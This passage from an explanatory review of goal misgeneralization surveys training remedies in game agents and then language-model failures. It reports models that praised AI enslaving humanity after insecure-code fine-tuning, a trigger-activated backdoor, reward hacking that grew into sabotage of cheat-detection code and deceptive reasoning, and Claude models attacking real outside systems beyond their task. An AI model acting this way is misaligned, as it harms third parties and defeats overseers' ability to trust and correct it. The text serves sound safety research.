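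In the earlier example, a policy that followed the proxy lost only 0.01 on average because revealing levels were rare. An adversary can choose only revealing levels, which raises the loss above 0.8. The paper proves that an agent which comes close to the lowest possible worst-case regret can't misgeneralize on any mix of the available levels. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy plays every level perfectly, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. An agent whose worst-case regret is within 0.01 of that minimum therefore falls at most 0.01 short on any level.

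The proof assumes an ideal training method, so the researchers also tested two practical ones. The first stores levels on which the agent has shown high regret and trains on them repeatedly. The second also creates similar levels by making small random edits to the stored ones. In the corner maze, every version of both methods produced an agent that went to the cheese when only 1 percent of the generated levels were revealing, a tenth of what ordinary training needed. The best combination worked in all three games even when only one generated level in 100,000 was revealing.

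That combination had an unrealistic advantage, because a separate program solved every level to find the best possible score. This score is usually unknown, so the more practical version used the highest score the agent had achieved on the level. In keys and chests, this estimate failed on levels with many keys and few chests. The agent seldom got a high score there by luck, so its estimated regret was small and the adversary passed over the levels it should have chosen. With this estimate, the method with edits did worse than ordinary training.

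When the generator produced no revealing levels for the adversary to choose, the method worked only if its edits could create them. The reward also has to be correct in those levels, and it may not be in unusual situations that the designers never considered.

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes another problem, which can arise when some regret is unavoidable, for example because an agent has to guess which of two identical doors leads to the goal. Once nothing can lower the worst-case regret further, the adversary keeps choosing levels with unavoidable regret, and the agent stops improving on others where it still could. The paper proposes a refined objective and an algorithm for it, and in its experiments agents trained this way kept learning after the ordinary method had stalled.

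### Asking for help

An agent could also ask for help when a situation is unfamiliar. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, and another, the mentor, with the coin in random places. They then tested the first agent on 1,000 levels where the coin had been moved. It could ask for help at any step, and the mentor then chose its action.

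The researchers first had the agent ask for help whenever it was unsure which action to take. They tried five measures of uncertainty, such as a low probability for the most likely action. All of them improved the agent's score, even when it asked very rarely, and none did significantly better than the others. But the agent rarely asked when it came to the coin. It mostly asked when it had reached the right-hand wall and the level hadn't ended, which would be too late in a situation where mistakes do harm.

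Trinh and colleagues then used a program that detects unusual inputs to decide when the agent should ask for help. The program did better when it examined the agent's internal activity than when it examined the picture. However, asking at random moments worked about as well as the better version, and significantly better than asking when the agent was unsure. They suspect that the random requests came earlier in the level, before the agent had passed the coin.

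To see how much better an agent could do, the researchers trained two more programs to decide when to ask for help. These trained on the test levels, which wouldn't be possible in practice. Both did far better than random asking, and better than the mentor playing alone. The program given the picture asked in 11.4 percent of steps when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't. The program given only the agent's internal activity asked less often when the coin was in view, 6.1 percent of the time against 13.4 percent. It had learned to ask near ledges, where many of the coins were.

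Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's network probably doesn't represent the coin. The evidence is indirect, since the program might have missed information that was there, but the conclusion is plausible because this agent never needed to detect the coin. Mini and colleagues studied a mouse that had trained with cheese that moved around a little, and its network did track the cheese. If a network doesn't represent what has changed, an agent that relies on the network's internal state to decide when to ask for help is unlikely to ask at the right time.

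The experiment also did not account for the mentor's time, and it used a mentor already trained to handle moved coins, a situation the first agent hadn't met.

### Feedback from a language model

A language model knows a good deal about mazes and cheese that a small game-playing network doesn't. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used GPT-4 Turbo to supervise the mouse in the corner maze:

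1. They trained the mouse for two thirds of the usual time, then gave GPT-4 examples of its routes as text and asked how it might fail elsewhere. In 80 percent of queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the cheese and its location always went together.
2. They let the mouse run in mazes with the cheese in random places, and asked GPT-4 which of two routes was better, for 1,800 pairs of routes.
3. They trained a reward model on these answers and used it as the reward for the rest of the mouse's training, which took place in the original mazes.

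They did this for ten sizes of the region around the corner where the cheese could appear in training. The mouse found misplaced cheese more often than with ordinary training for seven of the sizes, and about as often for the other three. The improvement was greatest for a region of size 4. There was no improvement when the cheese was always in the corner during training, because going to the corner then always meant reaching the cheese, so the new reward model had nothing to correct.

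GPT-4 solved only 10 percent of the mazes it tried, all of them needing three moves or fewer. But it was right 77 percent of the time when judging whether a given route reached the cheese, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Nait El Barj and Sautory see this as a sign that a model can supervise a task it can't do itself.

The 80 percent figure makes the first step look more impressive than it is. In the published example, GPT-4's suggestions also included moving walls, larger mazes, new starting points and decoy cheeses. The researchers acted only on the suggestion about the cheese, which they already knew was right. Designers working with a new system wouldn't know which suggestion was right, so they would have to try them all or guess.

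### Keeping several goals in play

Shah and colleagues suggest that a system could keep many of the policies that fit the training data and ask a person whenever those policies choose different actions. They mention training several networks side by side as one way to do this. In CoinRun, a network that goes for the coin and one that goes right would act the same way throughout training, but they would move in different directions once the coin was behind them.

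They report no experiment with it and expect difficulties. Keeping many networks takes a lot of computing resources. If the system acts only when all the networks agree, it may ask for help so often that it is useless. If it averages them instead, the result depends heavily on how plausible the designers initially thought each one was.

The networks might also all learn the same proxy. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, most of them preferred the yellow gem to the red line. A set of networks like these would often agree even if the gem was not what the designers wanted.

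### Policies that people can read

A designer might be able to spot a wrong goal before any test if the policy were simple enough to read. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) presents SYMPOL, a method that trains policies as decision trees, series of yes-or-no questions that end in an action. SYMPOL trains the tree itself, whereas some earlier methods trained a different kind of policy and then converted it into a tree, so the tree people read could differ from the policy that had learned the task.

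The paper tests it on a small grid where the agent has to reach a goal and avoid lava. The agent solved the task consistently, but its tree showed that it hadn't learned what the task was. When the researchers moved the goal or the lava, the agent got stuck, as they had expected from the tree. They then retrained it with the goal and lava in random positions.

The paper calls this goal misgeneralization, but Langosco and colleagues would have counted it as a capability failure, because an agent that gets stuck isn't competently pursuing any goal. The tree showed that the agent relied on fixed positions, which can cause either kind of failure.

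Marton (2026) includes the same case study in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* and notes that tree-based models have difficulty with images and text. It is therefore unclear whether a readable tree could play CoinRun from the screen image, let alone hold a conversation.

### What designers still have to foresee

The remedies differ in how much someone has to know about the new situation before the system meets it:

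| Remedy | What someone has to foresee | What else it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| More varied training | Which feature will change | A correct reward in the added situations |
| Choosing levels by regret | A range of levels wide enough to include revealing ones, but not the proxy | A correct reward there and a good estimate of the best score |
| Asking a mentor | Nothing, as far as the agent's own training goes | A mentor who can handle the new situation, and a request that comes in time |
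| Language model feedback | Which of the model's suggestions to act on | Some conflict between the goals in the original training |
| Keeping several goals | Nothing, if the intended goal is among them | Someone available to answer |
| Readable policies | Nothing specific, but a reader has to recognize a bad rule | A policy small enough to read, and a way to retrain it |

Shah and colleagues accept that no method can guarantee good behavior in every possible situation. They expect the worst failures to come from a model that deliberately deceives its designers. They think this deception gives researchers something to look for, because a model can deceive its designers only if it knows that they wouldn't approve of what it is doing. Tools for inspecting a network's internal workings might find that knowledge. Another model might also expose it, for example in a debate where each of two models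 is rewarded for showing the flaws in what the other has done. Training could then penalize the deception directly, although Shah and colleagues warn that this might instead produce a model that deceives the tools as well.

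## Language models and AI agents

The agents in CoinRun and the mazes each had one goal, set by one reward, whereas a language model gets a new goal with almost every prompt. People now also use these models as agents that do long tasks with little supervision. In 2022, the best examples of goal misgeneralization in language models were Gopher's needless questions and InstructGPT's advice on robbery, though the second may not have been an example. Later models have failed in more serious ways, but it is harder to tell whether those failures are goal misgeneralization. To qualify, the feedback in training must have been correct, the model must be competent in the new situation, and someone must be able to name the unintended goal.

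### Why the definition is harder to apply

Suppose a user asks a model to fix a bug, and it deletes the failing test. It may have misread the request, it may have been unable to find the bug, or training may have taught it to make tests pass by any means. Only the last is a wrong goal in the sense used here, because it comes from training rather than the prompt. It would show up only as a pattern across many prompts. The intended goal is also vague. Developers want something like "do what the user meant, within reasonable limits", and people can disagree about whether an action fits that.

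It is also hard to say what counts as a new situation. In CoinRun, anyone could check that the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level in training. A large language model has trained on so much text that someone could find something similar to almost any test in its training data. But no long real-world task exactly matches anything in training. Calling a failure "out of distribution" is therefore often a guess, especially for people who can't search the training data.

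Language models also have more than one base objective. Brown and Young describe how the leading models first learn to predict text, then learn from example answers, then from people's ratings, and then from tasks whose answers a program can check. Some of these stages are meant to shape a model's values and others its skills. In Brown and Young's mazes, early goals persisted through a single further round of training, so correct feedback in the last stage may not remove what a model learned in a flawed earlier stage.

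Some agents also keep notes from one task to the next, which makes it unclear when learning ends. *The Memory Trap* (2026) is about language agents that overgeneralize from benign interactions. An agent with memory could pick up an unwanted habit after training, much as Gopher picked one up from ten examples in a prompt.

Even the first condition, correct feedback, is hard to check. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, warns that feedback may reward work for looking correct rather than being correct. In a long task, a small difference between the intended and learned objectives can affect many actions before anyone notices.

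One remedy is to rate each step of the work as well as the result. The review notes that the evidence for this comes mainly from mathematics and doesn't show that it would detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long job. Rating each step might miss this. In CoinRun, someone who rated each move only for skill would approve of every jump the agent made on its way past the coin.

### Insecure code and malicious answers

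Training a model on a small number of bad examples can change how it behaves on subjects the examples did not cover. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without disclosing it. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight such questions, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned. Some recommended harming people, and some said that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

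In a second version of the training data, the user explained that they needed insecure code for a class on computer security. The code was just as insecure, but the model trained on these examples gave almost no malicious answers. The malicious answers of the model trained on the first version therefore seem to have come from what its examples implied about the assistant, that it would secretly harm the person it was helping, and not from the insecure code alone.

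Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. The model then gave misaligned answers to other questions only when the trigger was present, so ordinary testing would probably have missed the problem. A later version of the work, published in *Nature* in 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, reports misaligned answers in up to half of cases for some models.

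These models mostly stayed competent, at least at writing sensible text. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about sports. About 99 percent of their models' answers were coherent, compared with 67 percent in earlier work.

A model that praises tyranny in one answer and gives ordinary answers the next four times doesn't seem to be pursuing a particular goal. Its behavior may fit a malicious character better than a goal. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that is associated with toxic characters, and they could make the model more or less misaligned by strengthening or weakening the pattern.

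This case differs from goal misgeneralization most clearly because the training signal was wrong. The examples trained the model to secretly write insecure code, which nobody wants from an assistant. As in CoinRun, the training fit more than one goal, since "write insecure code" and "harm the user" both explained all 6,000 examples. Neither was an intended goal, though, while in CoinRun the intended goal was among those that fit. The model's later behavior fits the broader goal, "harm the user", better.

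### When cheating on tests spreads

Whereas Betley and colleagues wrote their bad examples on purpose, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied a flaw that can arise in ordinary training, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. The researchers, mostly at Anthropic, gave a model descriptions of ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a program exit before its tests can fail. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real Anthropic coding tasks where such cheating was possible.

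The model learned to cheat, as the researchers had expected. It also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. When they asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 percent of runs. When they simply asked about its goals, its private reasoning was deceptive about half the time, typically with a plan to give an answer that would make it look safe.

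In another version of the experiment, the researchers added a line to the training prompts that presented the cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated in almost every case, but its other misconduct fell by 75 to 90 percent. This matches the result with the computer security class, where training on the same kind of behavior had a different effect once the examples gave an innocent reason for it.

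*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes a simulated task that a model could complete only by attacking another organization's systems. Eight of the company's ordinary models never carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on its tasks did so in 38 percent of runs.

The table below compares these results with CoinRun.

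| | CoinRun | Insecure code | Cheating on tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Was the training signal correct?** | Yes | No, the examples were harmful | No, the tests accepted cheating |
| **What else fit the training?** | Going right | Harming the user | Getting around any rule that stands in the way |
| **Did the system stay competent?** | Yes, apart from some deaths | Yes, in its writing | Yes, in long coding tasks |
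| **Does one unintended goal predict the behavior?** | Fairly well | Poorly | Partly, since scoring well doesn't explain the sabotage |

By the strict definition, neither newer result is goal misgeneralization. One part of MacDiarmid and colleagues' study comes closer. After the model had learned to cheat, they gave it ordinary safety training, which used people's preferences to reward good behavior in conversations. The model then behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when working as an agent. The feedback in this second stage was correct, but it covered only conversations, and the model stayed competent outside them. More varied safety training reduced the problem, as training with misplaced coins did in CoinRun. However, the unwanted behavior came from the flawed first stage, and the second stage only failed to remove it.

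### Errors that repeat and errors that don't

A model that gives a malicious answer one time in five is inconsistent. Hägele and colleagues divided models' errors into bias (consistent errors) and variance (inconsistent errors). They found that variance made up a larger share of the errors when models reasoned for longer.

Harder questions take more reasoning, so their difficulty might explain this. To check, Hägele and colleagues took many answers to the same question and split them into a shorter and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but variance made up a substantially larger share of the error in the longer half. Letting models reason for longer had a much smaller effect and, for all but one of the models, slightly lowered variance's share of the error.

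Averaging several answers reduces variance but not bias. In one experiment, researchers collected 320 answers to each science question from OpenAI's o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance was inversely proportional to group size, so averages of 32 answers had about 1/32 of the original variance. An agent performing a task can rarely do this, because it usually can't undo an action and try again.

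The results on larger models report variance as a share of the remaining error, and this share can rise even when variance falls. For example, a small model might have a squared error of 10, with 8 from bias and 2 from variance, while a larger model has a squared error of 2, with 0.5 from bias and 1.5 from variance. The share from variance rises from 20 to 75 percent, even though the larger model has less of both. In Alibaba's Qwen3 models, variance fell more slowly with size than bias did on the hardest questions. That is a reason to expect a larger share of the remaining errors to be inconsistent, but it doesn't mean that larger models behave more erratically overall.

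Hägele and colleagues also suggest dividing the bias into two parts: the average difference between the model's behavior and its training objective, and the difference between that objective and what the designers intended. The CoastRunners boat's failure belongs in the second part. The CoinRun agent's habit of running past the coin belongs in the first, but so does an agent's habit of getting stuck on the same box every time.

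The division therefore doesn't match the distinction between capability robustness and objective robustness. Variance includes only the capability failures that vary between attempts, and the first part of the bias includes both wrong goals and predictable incompetence.

The researchers expect variance and the first part of the bias to approach zero as models become more capable, which would leave flawed objectives as the main problem. If they are right, goal misgeneralization should become less important. But their measurements provide little evidence about this, because the researchers repeated exam questions, coding tasks and safety questions without changing the situation so that the intended goal and a proxy would require different behavior. The CoinRun agent would also have shown almost no bias in tests that left the coin where it was during training.

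A low average error can also hide rare but serious failures. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) asks whether most existential risk from AI comes from systems that consistently have large unintended goals or from systems that have them only very rarely. RohanS is about 90 percent confident that today's systems try to do a reasonable version of what developers and users want on the vast majority of inputs, but thinks misalignment would pose a risk of more than 10 percent even if this remained true of every system ever built. Owen Cotton-Barratt replies that systems with consistent wrong goals account for most of the risk, though he thinks rare lapses make such systems considerably more likely to arise.

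### Mistaking the real internet for a simulation

Anthropic's September assessment mainly covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model had to find secret information on a fictional target. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

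The models acted competently after a shift from simulated environments to real ones. In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they had reached was part of the simulation. It withdrew that interpretation in September because it decided it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they wrote.

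The difference affects how to classify the failure. If a model really believes its surroundings are simulated, breaking into them may be what the test requires, and its error is factual. The fault lies in its goal if it would break in whatever it believed about them. Anthropic's researchers ran several experiments relevant to this distinction, mostly on Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident.

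To check whether the model could recognize the evidence, they first showed each result that Mythos 5 had received during the incident to a fresh copy of the model. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident itself, the model's written reasoning had clearly made that judgment in only 1 percent of cases. So the model could interpret the evidence but did not use that skill during the task.

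The researchers then replayed the incident from the point where the model was about to commit to its most harmful plan, adding stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 percent to 88 percent. But it went ahead with the plan about 45 percent of the time with or without the added evidence. This is hard to explain if the model's mistake about its surroundings was the only cause of its behavior.

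However, when the researchers added a line explicitly stating that the system was live on the public internet, the model never went ahead with the original route, although in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

A third explanation is momentum. The researchers inserted a reminder that the model should touch only the systems named in its task. The model stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40 percent of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier. The model's recent actions seem to have outweighed the instruction. That would help explain why the model continued, but not why it first left its test environment.

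Mythos 5 was capable of staying within bounds by Shah and colleagues' standard, because a better prompt could stop it from exceeding them. Its behavior fits an unintended goal such as "finish the task, even if it harms others", but that goal gives no reason to expect that a timely reminder would stop it.

The other incidents fit other explanations. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company but assumed the test allowed the attack because the company had the same name as the fictional target. It attacked much less often in replays that included clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

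An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and reached the wrong answer, as it did in 75 percent of replays. The researchers also ran replays from around the point where its original target had gone offline, and allowed it to quit the task without penalty. It quit in every one, which a model determined to find the secret information would have had no reason to do.

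In Hägele and colleagues' terms, much of this looks like bias (consistent error) rather than variance (unpredictable error). All four Opus 4.7 runs in the incident attacked the same company, and in a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs. But Anthropic found no sign of a goal beyond the assigned task, cooperation between agents, or attempts to evade oversight, so the consistency is not evidence of a hidden plan.

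It also isn't clear that the training feedback was correct. Many of Anthropic's training tasks take place in simulations, so a model that concludes "this is a simulation" is usually right in training, just as heading right usually led to the coin. In about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model used this conclusion to excuse reckless, dishonest or destructive actions. Most of these episodes were computer tasks, some with faults that made the intended solution impossible. But such excuses became less common during training, so the reward doesn't seem to have directly encouraged them. Anthropic did not find a single root cause.

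One training experiment suggests that the failure was partly due to a lack of variety in the training tasks. Anthropic had built some deliberately impossible tasks and rewarded the model only for accepting this and stopping. It left them out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because of weak evidence that they made models lazy, and now thinks the omission was a mistake. The researchers later resumed training from a midway point with a larger set of these tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, the median score for biased reasoning fell from 6 to 2, compared with 4 for the released Mythos 5. Unlike most training tasks, these separate the goal of finishing the task from the goal of doing what the developers want.

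It is also debatable whether the episode was mainly a failure of alignment. None of the prompts listed which systems the models were allowed to attack, and Anthropic thinks nothing would have happened if its partner had isolated the tests from the internet. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) observe that people in AI safety have largely treated this year's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic as a crisis for alignment, and they look for a middle ground between that view and the cybersecurity community's. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is conducting an independent investigation of the Anthropic incidents.

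More tests of the same kind may not settle the question. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Researchers usually worry that a model will behave better when it notices a test, but in Anthropic's incidents, the models seem to have behaved worse because they treated the real world as a test. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, still took severely harmful actions in about a third of runs of the simulated version, but only after writing that their surroundings were fake. They were right, so the test can't show how they would behave on the real internet.

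### Low risk because of limited capability

The safety assessments that companies now publish also distinguish between what a model can do and what it would try to do. The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins with a claim about capability, that the company's models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". The next three claims are about alignment, including one that the models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects all their behavior. Other claims concern safeguards that would limit any damage.

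Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that chapter for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

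The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication or removed parts of it, but removed nothing. Based on examples missing from the public version of the report, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

"Capability" in this judgment means how much a model can do, not whether its skills carry over to unfamiliar situations, but the reasoning is the same as Mikulik's.

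The risk could grow quickly as models become more capable. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 10 percent chance of having a dangerous goal and, if it has one, a 1 in 1,000 chance of achieving it. The overall risk is 1 in 10,000. If the next model is equally likely to have a dangerous goal but has a 1 in 10 chance of achieving it, the risk rises to 1 in 100.

The chapter acknowledges as limitations that models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic thinks, and that capabilities may change suddenly as models grow. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, examined whether Anthropic's models could speed up AI research. METR had much more access to internal data for this review. It again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed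 the company's early warning threshold.
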